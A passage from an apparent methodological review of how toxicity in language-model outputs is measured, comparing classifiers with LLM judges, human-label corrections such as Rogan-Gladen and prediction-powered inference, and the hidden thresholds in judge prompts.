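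A visible definition is useful only if the model follows it, and some early evidence suggests that models may rely on their own notion of toxicity instead. When Schick and colleagues removed the definition and simply asked about "toxic language", the larger models still worked reasonably well. The largest GPT-2 model did about equally well with every definition they tried. This evidence is weak because the definitions were all fairly similar, but it suggests a simple test, which is to change the definition in a way that should change some labels and see whether those labels change.

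Wang and Chang give another reason to avoid training on labelled comments. Online comments that mention minority groups are often labelled toxic, and a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. A judge that has never trained on those labels is less likely to learn that association. Using such a judge could plausibly reduce the false alarms over the word "gay" that Welbl and colleagues found, but this argument rests on how the models are trained. Wang and Chang's own judges performed too close to chance to show whether it works.

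Judges can also read a conversation. "I completely agree" is harmless after a remark about the weather and quite different after a call to drive immigrants out of town. Cheruvu and colleagues tested replies that agree with toxic remarks, express biased opinions, or overlook signs that the user is at risk, for instance of self-harm. Perspective caught 84% of the first kind but only 20% of the last. It was never meant to detect a failure to notice distress, and such a reply can be dangerous without being rude. A judge that flags it may be doing something useful, but its toxic rate then covers more than toxicity in the usual sense. (Many users don't take advantage of context at all: the judge in Rodríguez and colleagues' toxicity test saw one sentence at a time.)

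In *How Growing Toxicity Manifests*, Joh, Li and Hemsley (2025) wanted to find people whose posts about immigration on X became more or less toxic over six months. Neither Perspective nor Detoxify measures severity, so a user could move from mild insults to vicious ones with little change in the score. For this reason, they asked a language model to rate each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (highly toxic).

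They first compared two small models with human ratings, and the correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.72 for Gemma 3 4B. They chose Gemma because GPT-4.1 nano cost nearly ten times as much. They analysed about 4.65 million posts, and rating the posts cost $20.52. A small judge can therefore be almost as affordable as a free classifier, though this isn't true of a large one that writes out its reasoning. A severity scale also brings back the need for a threshold, because anyone who wants a toxic rate from ratings of 1 to 5 has to decide whether a 3 counts as toxic.

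In other languages, the choice may depend on which method works better. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared automatic ratings of toxicity with human ones in nine languages, and its classifier beat all the language-model judges only in Chinese.

In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) considered using Perspective in low-cost tests of toxicity, bias and truthfulness, but rejected it because an outside service can change its method or go offline. Perspective also scores only toxicity, while a language model judge can assess bias through the same interface. The team instead asked Claude Haiku for toxicity scores from 0.0 to 1.0, and all three tests together cost less than $2.

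Srikantha and colleagues' worry about Perspective has proved justified, but their replacement, Claude Haiku, is also an outside service that Anthropic can change or retire. A judge with downloadable weights would avoid both risks. The study also provides little evidence of how well the judge works, because it used only 30 toxicity prompts, all four models refused every one, and a program gave replies containing certain refusal phrases a score of 0.05 without using the judge. The average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.085, and Srikantha and colleagues attribute the differences to how the models worded their refusals.

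Finally, the same judge can check for problems that a toxicity score misses. Saadatinia and colleagues study steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) while it generates text. Steering too hard can turn the output into nonsense, which is rarely toxic, so they had GPT-5.4 mini rate fluency as well as toxicity. In one example, steering with an older method lowered a threatening continuation's toxicity from 2.0 to 0.0, but its fluency was 0.12 out of 2 both before and after. The toxicity rating alone would have made this look like a complete success, while the fluency rating showed that the output was still poor. A researcher who measures toxicity with a classifier could add the same fluency check.

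### Two measures of the same outputs

Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple used both a classifier and a judge on the same outputs, which allows a rare direct comparison. They were also testing steering. Their method, Linear-AcT, compares a model's activations on toxic and harmless sentences, then fits a straight-line formula for each activation that moves it from its toxic range to its harmless one. A simpler version, Mean-AcT, shifts each activation by a fixed amount. They compared both versions with three earlier methods, ActAdd, AURA and ITI-C.

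Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B each generated one continuation for each of 1,000 random prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. A classifier based on the language model RoBERTa and a judge, Llama3-8B-instruct, both labelled the continuations. The judge's prompt describes it as "a highly accurate toxicity classification model" and includes instructions to output "yes" only if the sentence is toxic and "no" if it is neutral or non-toxic, but doesn't define "toxic".

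These are the toxic rates in percent, with the spread over five runs where the paper gives one:

| Method | Gemma2-2B, classifier | Gemma2-2B, judge | Llama3-8B, classifier | Llama3-8B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 ± 0.32 | 13.42 ± 1.08 | 5.80 | 15.00 |
| ActAdd | 3.96 ± 0.24 | 13.43 ± 1.42 | 5.57 ± 0.45 | 15.73 ± 0.21 |
| AURA | 2.12 ± 0.27 | 9.04 ± 0.66 | 1.90 ± 0.61 | 8.12 ± 0.85 |
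| ITI-C | 0.74 ± 0.18 | 5.36 ± 0.91 | 1.60 ± 0.22 | 6.53 ± 0.66 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 ± 0.44 | 4.10 ± 0.41 | 1.38 ± 0.17 | 5.60 ± 0.34 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 4.14 ± 0.55 | 1.35 ± 0.39 | 6.68 ± 0.81 |

By both measures, steering reduces toxicity, and ActAdd reduces it far less than the other methods do. But the judge flagged about three times as many of the original Gemma continuations as the classifier did, and about seven times as many after Linear-AcT. As a result, toxicity falls by a factor of 7.5 when measured with the classifier, which is the paper's headline figure, and by a factor of 3.2 when measured with the judge.

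The comparison contains no human labels, so it can't show which reduction factor is closer to the truth. The judge may understate the reduction by flagging harmless texts. For example, if the true rate fell from 10% to 1%, a judge that caught 90% of toxic texts but also flagged 3% of harmless ones would measure a fall from 11.7% to about 3.9%, only a threefold drop. Alternatively, the classifier may miss milder or more indirect toxicity that remains after steering, in which case its factor of 7.5 overstates the reduction.

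On Llama3-8B, the classifier and the judge also produce different rankings of the best methods. Linear-AcT is first by the classifier but third by the judge, behind Mean-AcT and ITI-C. Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. Linear-AcT leads Mean-AcT by 0.03 percentage points on the classifier, far less than the spread of either method, and trails ITI-C by 0.15 points on the judge, well within the spread.

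Mean-AcT's 1.08-point lead over Linear-AcT, as scored by the judge, is the only gap that stands out. It is larger than either method's spread (0.34 and 0.81) but slightly smaller than their sum. If the spreads are standard deviations over five runs, the difference is probably real, but it shouldn't carry much weight because it is one of many possible comparisons. The results suggest that the classifier can't separate the top three methods on Llama3-8B, and that the judge gives some evidence for Mean-AcT.

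The paper's fuller results include a clearer case, where the methods act on a different part of Llama3-8B, its MLP layers. The classifier gives AURA 1.90% and Mean-AcT 2.10%, a difference well within the spread. The judge gives them 8.12% and 10.65%, with spreads of about one point or less, so it detects a difference that the classifier doesn't. The two instruments don't clearly rank any pair of methods in opposite orders in the paper's toxicity results.

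The classifier also had an advantage that the table doesn't show. Most of the methods have an adjustable strength, and Rodríguez and colleagues chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity by the classifier, as long as the model's ability to predict ordinary text didn't suffer much. They also reported the best type of layer for each method. The classifier's figures are therefore the best of several attempts, and part of each low figure may be luck. The judge's scores weren't used to choose the settings, so the smaller reduction it measured is a useful check, even though the judge is an instruction-tuned relative of one of the two models it graded.

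## The case for correcting any automatic label with human labels

The classifier and the judge in the Apple comparison gave different estimates of how much steering reduced toxicity, and without human labels nobody can tell which was closer to the truth. Supporters of a third view think most published toxic rates have this problem. Classifiers and judges both make mistakes, so a toxic rate means little until researchers measure how often the classifier or judge behind it errs. They can then use simple arithmetic to remove much of the effect of those errors from the rate.

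### From the observed rate to the true rate

Let $\theta$ be the true toxic rate by human labels, $p$ the share of outputs that the instrument flags, and TPR and FPR its true-positive and false-positive rates. The instrument correctly flags a fraction TPR of the toxic share $\theta$ and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the harmless share $1-\theta$. Adding the two gives the observed rate:

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

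Suppose a model writes 200 toxic texts in 10,000, a true rate of 2%. An instrument with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.95 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05 would flag 190 of the 200 toxic texts and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones, for a total of 680 flags and a measured rate of 6.8%.

Suppose a safety measure cuts the true rate to 0.5%. The observed rate falls only to about 5.5%, because the harmless texts still produce nearly 500 false alarms. The measure removed three quarters of the toxicity, but anyone comparing the raw rates would think it had removed a fifth.

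To recover the true rate, subtract FPR from both sides of the formula and divide by what multiplies $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the first model, this gives (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.02, and for the second, (0.0545 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.005. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and it works just as well for a score classifier at a fixed threshold.

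With these error rates, the observed rate is higher than the true rate only when fewer than half of the texts are toxic. If 90% were toxic, the observed rate would be 86%. But toxic rates for current models are usually far below half, so false alarms are the main worry.

### What a small labelled sample can do

To get TPR and FPR, researchers have people label a sample of the model's outputs and compare the instrument's labels with theirs.

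TPR and FPR are only estimates, and when toxicity is rare the corrected rate is very sensitive to errors in FPR. If the FPR estimated from the sample is 4% instead of the true 5%, the corrected rate for the first model is 3.1% instead of 2%. If the estimate is 6%, the corrected rate is 0.9%, and at 7% it is slightly negative, which is impossible. A much larger error in TPR, 85% instead of 95%, only changes the corrected rate to 2.25%.

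A confidence interval has to include this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs that the instrument labelled, $m_0$ is the number of texts that people labelled harmless, and $m_1$ is the number that they labelled toxic. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Running the instrument on more outputs shrinks only the first term, and the other two shrink only with more human labels. If the instrument barely separates toxic from harmless texts, the denominator is small, which makes all three terms larger.

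For the model with a true rate of 2%, 200 randomly chosen human labels give an interval of about ±3.4 percentage points, even if the judge has labelled millions of outputs. A thousand labels narrow the interval to ±1.5 points, and about 9,000 narrow it to ±0.5.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge flags 30% of harmless texts and 30% of all texts, so the corrected rate is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. An interval 10 points wide is also of little use for a model that produces toxic text 2% of the time.

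The mix of labels matters too. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten toxic and ten harmless texts, then using the estimated error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels. By their rule, the worked example should have roughly 14 harmless texts for each toxic one, since FPR needs the most precise estimate.

An obvious alternative is to ignore the judge and count the toxic texts in the human-labelled sample. For the 2% model, this is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues work out when each approach is better. For a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, the correction is better only if the true rate lies between about 6% and 94%. They also assessed seven judges using people's votes in head-to-head comparisons between chatbots. None was accurate enough for the correction to be better, though stronger judges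 such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

However, ignoring the judge wastes some information. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine a small set of human labels with a large set of machine predictions. The method measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the labelled texts, then subtracts that gap from the judge's average on all the texts. It doesn't require estimating the judge's two error rates.

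Suppose people label 1,000 of the outputs and find 24 toxic texts, while the judge flags 74, so the judge's rate is 5 percentage points too high on this sample. The judge flags 6.8% of all the outputs, and subtracting those 5 points gives a corrected estimate of 1.8%. The method makes no assumption about how the judge works or how accurate it is, though a more accurate judge gives a narrower confidence interval. The labelled texts and the rest must come from the same distribution, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes in applying the method to opinion surveys.

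A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with that by adding a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $h$ is the toxic rate that people found in the sample, and $p_{\text{sample}}$ and $p_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's rates on the sample and on all the outputs. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the human rate alone. The procedure picks the weight $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance. In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.28, which moves the estimate only from the human rate of 2.4% to 2.2%. The weight is low because most of the judge's flags are false alarms at this toxic rate, so a slightly high number of flags is weak evidence of a high number of toxic texts.

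The table shows roughly how many randomly sampled human labels each method needs. The numbers come from applying the variance formulas to a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 that has labelled an unlimited number of outputs.

| True toxic rate and target interval | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Original prediction-powered method | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, within ±0.5 points | 3,000 | 9,000 | 7,300 | 2,300 |
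| 30%, within ±3 points | 900 | 250 | 210 | 200 |

Using the judge reduces the human labeling needed by more than three quarters when the true rate of toxic outputs is 30%, which a model might reach on prompts designed to provoke toxicity. When the true rate is 2%, the reduction is at most a quarter, and only with the right method.

A judge with fewer false alarms would help much more. If FPR were 0.5% and TPR only 0.80, PPI++ would need about 1,200 labels for the 2% model instead of 2,300. When measuring rare toxicity, it is therefore worth missing some toxic texts to avoid false alarms. A researcher using a score classifier can do this by raising the threshold.

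### Two methods tested on toxicity data

Two 2026 papers that share several authors tested corrections of this kind on toxicity data. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a preset limit, rather than estimating the rate itself. They aim for at most a 5% chance of passing a model that is over the limit.

Their procedure first estimates the judge's TPR and FPR from a small human-labelled set. It then converts the limit into the share of outputs the judge would flag for a model exactly at the limit. With the error rates of the worked example, a 25% limit becomes 27.5%. Finally, it lowers the converted limit to allow for chance in both the judge's labels and the estimated error rates. With 100 human labels (25 toxic and 75 harmless) and 10,000 judge labels, the pass mark is about 23.8%, and a model passes if the judge flags a smaller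 share than that.

This works badly for low limits. If the limit were 2%, the same formula with 100 human labels would put the pass mark near 3.2%. This judge flags 5% of harmless texts, so even a model that never wrote anything toxic would usually fail.

In the toxicity test, Feng and colleagues had small language models classify comments from one of Jigsaw's public competitions as toxic or not, and tested whether the procedure could certify that a classifier's error rate was below various limits. The test did not measure how often a model writes toxic text. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each classification was wrong. Feng and colleagues gave it two different prompts and counted an error only when it judged the classification wrong under both, which raised TPR and lowered FPR compared with either prompt alone.

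Over 1,000 repetitions with fresh samples, the procedure kept false passes at about 5%. It failed fewer acceptable classifiers than a test that used only the human labels when the judge was good, but more when the judge was poor. Results were similar on generated text, where the test measured how often the chatbot Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, a broader category than toxicity. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better than the new procedure. Feng and colleagues accept this in exchange for knowing the judge's error rates, which help a researcher choose between judges.

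None of the practical methods came close to a hypothetical test given the judge's true error rates, because those rates are hard to estimate from few labels. In the paper's examples, four samples of 25 tweets, all with the same classifier and judge, gave FPR estimates of 53%, 0%, 16% and 8%. Feng and colleagues picked these samples to show two tests giving opposite results, so the estimates vary more than usual, but 25 labels clearly aren't enough. The guarantee is also approximate, because it relies on a normal approximation that, according to the paper, may lose precision when the labelled set is tiny or failures are rare.

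*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (April 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood as a way to get more out of few human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates TPR and FPR first and then puts them into the formula. Constrained maximum likelihood instead looks for the toxic rate, TPR and FPR that together make all the observed labels most probable, so the large judge-labelled set also helps estimate the error rates. For example, a judge that flags 6.8% of all outputs can hardly have an FPR of 10%. The method also restricts TPR and FPR to ranges that the human labels make plausible, which keeps a small sample from producing extreme values. If the true error rates lie outside those ranges, the result has a small bias.

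On the Jigsaw comments, where the quantity was again a classifier's error rate, the method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than the best alternatives, which included PPI++. A second version sorts the texts into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately, because a judge is likely to make more mistakes when its confidence is lower. That version cut the squared error by up to about 23%, and by more than 30% on Alpaca's unsafe answers when labels were scarce. These gains are useful but modest, since a 23% reduction in squared error makes a typical error about 12% smaller.

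A more worrying simulation in the same paper shows that the method can be much less accurate than human labels alone when toxicity is rare, even with an excellent judge. The simulated judge had a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.01, and the method used 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. At a true rate of 2%, the root-mean-square error was about 1.2 points, slightly better than with human labels alone. At a true rate of 1%, it was nearly 8 points, compared with about 1 point for human labels alone. The average estimate was 1.8%, so a few wildly wrong results must have caused most of the error. At that rate, more than a third of samples of 100 contain no toxic text, so they can't be used to estimate TPR.

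### When the correction fails

So far each model has had its own labelled sample. It would be much cheaper to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every model. The arithmetic also looks attractive, since in a comparison of two models FPR cancels out:

$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the worked example, the gap is (6.8 − 5.45) / 0.90 = 1.5 points, and a small error in FPR barely affects it.

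This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error on both models. Suppose the safer model sometimes quotes insults in order to reject them, which raises the judge's FPR on its outputs from 5% to 6.5%. The observed rate is then 6.9%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 2.2%, slightly higher than the original model's true rate of 2%, although the safer model's true rate is only 0.5%.

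Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case that was far worse, though it didn't involve toxicity. LLM judges graded the answers of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 points, but according to the raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large, it was behind by 12.7. After a correction with shared error rates, it was behind by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The correction increased the error, and the interval excluded the true difference.

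The cause was that the judge graded Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's. TPR minus FPR was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, which means the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval (5.9 to 23.7) still missed the true gap. A good toxicity judge should do better than this, but whether its errors depend on which model wrote the text is a separate question.

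Fiedler recommends measuring TPR minus FPR for each model before sharing a correction, and not sharing it if the models clearly differ on this measure. A difference near zero is not enough to make sharing safe. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and this check looked favourable, but the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

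When toxicity is rare, the check can also miss a difference in error rates that matters. If the true-positive and false-positive rates were both 1.5 points higher for the safer model, the difference between the two rates would be unchanged, but the measured improvement would still disappear. Comparing the models' false-positive rates directly is better, and Fiedler asks for both error rates to appear in any report. But detecting a 1.5-point gap takes nearly 2,000 labelled harmless texts from each model, and a team with that many labels has little reason to use the same error rates for both models.

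A similar problem arises when the labelled texts differ from the texts under study, and it affects the correction methods differently. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, 50% of the target data were positive cases, while the share in the labelled data varied from 25% to 75%. The judge's error rates stayed the same. The Rogan-Gladen correction remained accurate, but the original prediction-powered method did not. A researcher who labels equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts can therefore use Rogan-Gladen directly but must reweight the sample for prediction-powered inference.

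None of the methods here works if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled texts and the texts being measured, so the labels need to come from the outputs under study. Error rates measured on an existing set of labelled comments may not apply to chatbot answers. Gehman and colleagues agreed with Perspective noticeably less often on model outputs than on web documents.

The human labels also need to be right, because every correction treats them as the truth. If people wrongly label 1% of harmless texts as toxic, even a perfect correction will give a rate of about 3% for a model whose true rate is 2%. Human raters also disagree about what is toxic, so the correct label is itself uncertain. The prompt for Feng and colleagues' judge contains sample verdicts, presumably chosen to match the Jigsaw labels. "Stay out of it, it's none of your business" counts as unsafe, but telling two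 people to get a life counts as safe. A judge corrected to such labels will reproduce those choices, odd or not. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the annotations carries over into the certificate.

### Is it worth the cost?

The strongest practical objection is that researchers adopted automatic labels to avoid human labelling, which is expensive and can harm the labellers. If every new model needs a few thousand new human labels, using a judge seems to save very little.

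The number of human labels a study needs depends on the precision it requires, not on how many outputs it has. For the same precision, a team with ten million outputs needs no more labels than a team with 100,000. Where toxicity is common, as in tests with provocative prompts, a few hundred are enough. Researchers can also reuse the labels. As Fiedler points out, when a better judge appears, they can run it on the texts they have already labelled to get its error rates.

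For rare toxicity, the objection is largely right. The estimate depends mostly on the human labels, and a typical judge adds little. But that doesn't justify reporting the judge's raw rate, which by the same calculation consists mostly of false alarms. A team that can get only 200 labels can still publish the wide interval they give, and Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such cases.

Sometimes a study needs only an upper bound on the true rate. Since false alarms can only add to the observed rate $p$, the true rate can't be higher than $p/\text{TPR}$. If a judge flags 0.3% of a model's outputs and catches at least 80% of toxic texts, the true rate is below 0.4%, apart from sampling error, whatever the false-positive rate is. To know that the judge catches at least 80%, researchers would still need labelled toxic texts like the ones the model writes.

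## Does a judge remove the threshold or hide it?

A score classifier labels text as toxic based on a threshold that researchers can see and move. A judge also switches from "no" to "yes" at some point, and that point determines how much toxicity it reports, but researchers have no number to inspect or adjust. Supporters of judges count the lack of a numeric threshold as an advantage.

### The threshold in a yes-or-no answer

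Take the simplest judge, which answers "yes" when the logit of "yes" is higher than the logit of "no". Call the difference $d = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$. The formula for the probability of "yes" then becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

When $d$ is zero, $p$ is exactly 0.5, and it rises as $d$ rises. So the texts for which "yes" has the higher logit are exactly the texts for which $p$ is above 0.5. Other thresholds work the same way. Solving $p > t$ for $d$ gives

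$$d > \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.9, a text counts as toxic only if the logit for "yes" is at least 2.2 higher than the logit for "no", but with a threshold of 0.1, it still counts as toxic when the "yes" logit is almost 2.2 lower.

For the sentence about the idiot on the night bus, the logits were 3.1 and 2.4, so $d$ is 0.7 and $p$ is 0.67. It counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.55, which requires $d$ to be at least 0.20, but not at 0.70, which requires at least 0.85.

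Suppose the researcher adds "Answer yes only if the text is clearly toxic" to the prompt, and the logits become 2.6 and 2.9. The difference is now −0.3, $p$ is 0.43, and the judge answers "no". If the new wording lowered $d$ by 1.0 for every text, it would have the same effect as keeping the old prompt and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.73. But a real rewording changes $d$ more for some texts than for others, so its effect is less predictable than that of a threshold. Raising a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 can only remove texts from the set it flags, while a stricter prompt can remove some texts and add new ones.

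A reasonable argument for a threshold of 0.5 is that it would produce the fewest errors if $p$ were the true probability that people would call the text toxic. Gehman and colleagues made the same argument for Perspective. For a judge, as for Perspective, the argument holds only if the scores are calibrated.

### Written answers, ratings and fractions

A judge that writes its answer follows the same rule, as long as the program always takes the most probable word and that word is "yes" or "no". If the judge writes out its reasoning first, that text precedes the answer and so affects $d$.

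Some programs sample the answer instead, which is equivalent to drawing a new threshold at random between 0 and 1 for each text. Over many runs, the average toxic rate approaches the average of $p$, just as the mean classifier score is the toxic rate averaged over all thresholds.

With a rating scale, the researcher has to choose the threshold after all. *Watch Your Language* (2023) had three language models, all old now, rate comments from 1 to 10 and compared cut-offs of 2, 3 and 4. For GPT-4, moving from 2 to 4 raised precision from 0.58 to 0.68 and lowered recall from 0.95 to 0.83. F1 hardly moved, from 0.72 to 0.74. But recall divided by precision gives the number of flagged comments for each toxic one, and that fell from 1.64 to 1.22. Two researchers could therefore report nearly the same F1 for the same judge and toxic rates that differ by a third. (Gemini Pro's figures barely changed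 between the cut-offs, so it must have given few ratings of 2 or 3.)

Tools that score toxicity as a fraction can contain two thresholds. In the current version of DeepEval, Confident AI's evaluation software, the toxicity score is the share of opinions in an answer that are not toxic. By default an answer needs a score of 0.5 to pass, so an answer with six polite opinions and four vicious ones passes. In a hybrid mode, a separate model called Jev answers a yes-or-no question about each opinion, and the opinion counts as toxic if the probability of "yes" is at least 0.5. The documentation includes a careful rubric for toxicity, with examples, but doesn't explain why either threshold is 0.5. Its advice for users who get false alarms on blunt feedback is to lower the passing score, which is ordinary threshold tuning.

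### Fifteen judges with one prompt

The clearest early evidence on how much the hidden threshold matters comes from *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (González-Bustamante, 2024), which compares Perspective with 15 language models on Spanish-language tweets about protests in Argentina and Chile.

The collection held more than 3.5 million tweets. González-Bustamante scored them all with Perspective and sampled 1,000, half from each country, with equal numbers from each fifth of Perspective's scale. Two of five trained coders labelled each sampled tweet using Perspective's definition of toxicity, and they agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa was 0.94). The language models got the same definition and an instruction to answer only "TOXIC" or "NONTOXIC".

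The paper doesn't report toxic rates, but they follow from its other figures. At a threshold of 0.70, Perspective had a precision of 1, so all its errors were toxic tweets that it missed. It was wrong on 24.4% of the tweets and missed 45.7% of the toxic ones, so the share of toxic tweets by human label was 0.244 / 0.457, or 53%. Multiplying that share by an instrument's recall and dividing by its precision gives the share that the instrument flagged. Here are the results for Perspective and five of the judges:

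| Instrument | Precision | Recall | F1 | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | | | | 53% |
| Perspective at 0.55 | 0.975 | 0.800 | 0.879 | 44% |
| Perspective at 0.70 | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.704 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.991 | 0.844 | 72% |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral | 0.859 | 0.813 | 0.835 | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 0.737 | 0.953 | 0.831 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.659 | 0.931 | 0.772 | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.762 | 87% |

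Perspective had both the highest and the lowest F1 of all 16 instruments, depending on the threshold, which is a good reason not to take a threshold on trust. But the judges' toxic rates varied even more, from 51% to 87%, although they all had the same definition and instructions and nobody chose their operating points. GPT-4o and Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral had almost the same F1, but GPT-4o caught nearly all the toxic tweets and flagged about 41% of the harmless ones, while Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral balanced false positives and false negatives. A researcher who chose between them by F1 would have changed the toxic rate by 21 points without noticing.

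Only one of the 15 judges flagged fewer tweets than the coders did. Other researchers had also found that language models tend to flag too much. According to *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo classifies the comment "Yes you are." as toxic when it appears alone. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Hatred and Toxicity Detection with Meta-Toxic Knowledge Graph*, attribute this tendency to excessive sensitivity to subjects such as race and religion.

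The sample was spread evenly over Perspective's scale, so Perspective was bound to flag about 45% of it at a threshold of 0.55 and 30% at 0.70. Those rates therefore don't measure how toxic the protests were. The sample also contains far more borderline tweets than a random one would, which probably exaggerates the judges' false alarms. The shared definition came from Perspective and may have favored it, and all of the models are old.

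Later work on Spanish and on the same kind of benchmark doesn't settle the question. González-Bustamante (2024) later started the TextClass Benchmark, an ongoing comparison that ranks models with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Elo ratings show which model does better overall but not whether it flags too much or too little. *Nuanced Toxicity Detection in Spanish* (2026) found that a compact model with 125 million parameters did as well as much larger ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, and attributed this to domain adaptation.

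### Newer judges on ordinary comments

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), a much larger study with current models, avoids the problem of the pre-sorted sample. It uses 1.25 million comments from news sites, and toxicity is about as common in the sample as it was on the sites. Crowd workers had already labelled each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. Yue gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same question and definitions, and counted "very toxic" and "toxic" answers as toxic. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Yue added the probabilities of those two answers and applied a threshold of 0.5.

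Yue also moved the thresholds so that some instruments flagged as many comments as the crowd did. For Haiku this required a different prompt, which asked for a rating from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition. The last column is computed from the others. (Sonnet and the Haiku ratings cover a sample of about 61,000 comments.)

| Instrument | Comments flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Flags that match the crowd |
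|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority | 7.6% | | | |
| Haiku, own answer | 22.3% | 65.1% | 18.8% | 22% |
| Sonnet, own answer | 27.1% | 74.5% | 23.2% | 21% |
| Qwen at 0.5 | 57.0% | 92.2% | 54.1% | 12% |
| Haiku ratings, at the crowd's rate | 7.5% | 36.6% | 5.2% | 37% |
| Qwen, at the crowd's rate | 7.5% | 27.5% | 5.8% | 28% |
| Detoxify at 0.6 | 3.8% | 34.8% | 1.2% | 70% |
| Detoxify, at the crowd's rate | 7.6% | 54.2% | 3.8% | 54% |

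The answer to the same question was 7.6%, 22.3%, 27.1% or 57.0%, depending on who or what answered it. The classifier, Detoxify, was no better at matching the crowd's rate, since its usual threshold gave a rate half as high. But unlike with a language model judge, a researcher can see that threshold and lower it.

Haiku's four-option answer leaves much less room for adjustment. Counting only "very toxic" comments lowers the toxic rate from 22.3% to 0.9%, with no option in between. Yue repeatedly drew samples of 500 human labels and chose the cut-off with the best kappa, which was the original one in 97% of draws. A researcher who tuned the judge this way would still have reported a toxic rate about three times the crowd's.

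A judge can lean towards or away from "toxic". In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six open models choose whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Half of the items were harmful, in a broader sense than toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. On a collection that is half harmful, Llama would give a rate of about 89% and OLMo about 28%. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu ran for reference, also erred towards missing harm, flagging 10% of the harmless items and missing 19% of the harmful ones.

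Rodríguez and colleagues used the direct predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B as a judge alongside a classifier, and the judge flagged three times as many continuations as the classifier did. If the two Llama versions behave alike, a low hidden threshold could explain much of that difference.

### How far the wording moves the rate

Yue ran Haiku with several versions of the prompt on the same sample, or nearly the same. The original prompt gave between 22.2% and 22.5% each time, so most of the variation below comes from the prompts themselves:

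- A plain yes-or-no question with Perspective's definition gave 20.6%.
- New wording with the answer options in reverse order gave 20.1%.
- A note that addressing someone as "you" is not in itself toxic gave 20.4%.
- Extended thinking before the answer gave 24.0%.
- Eight labelled examples gave 22.8%, and sixteen gave 26.3%.

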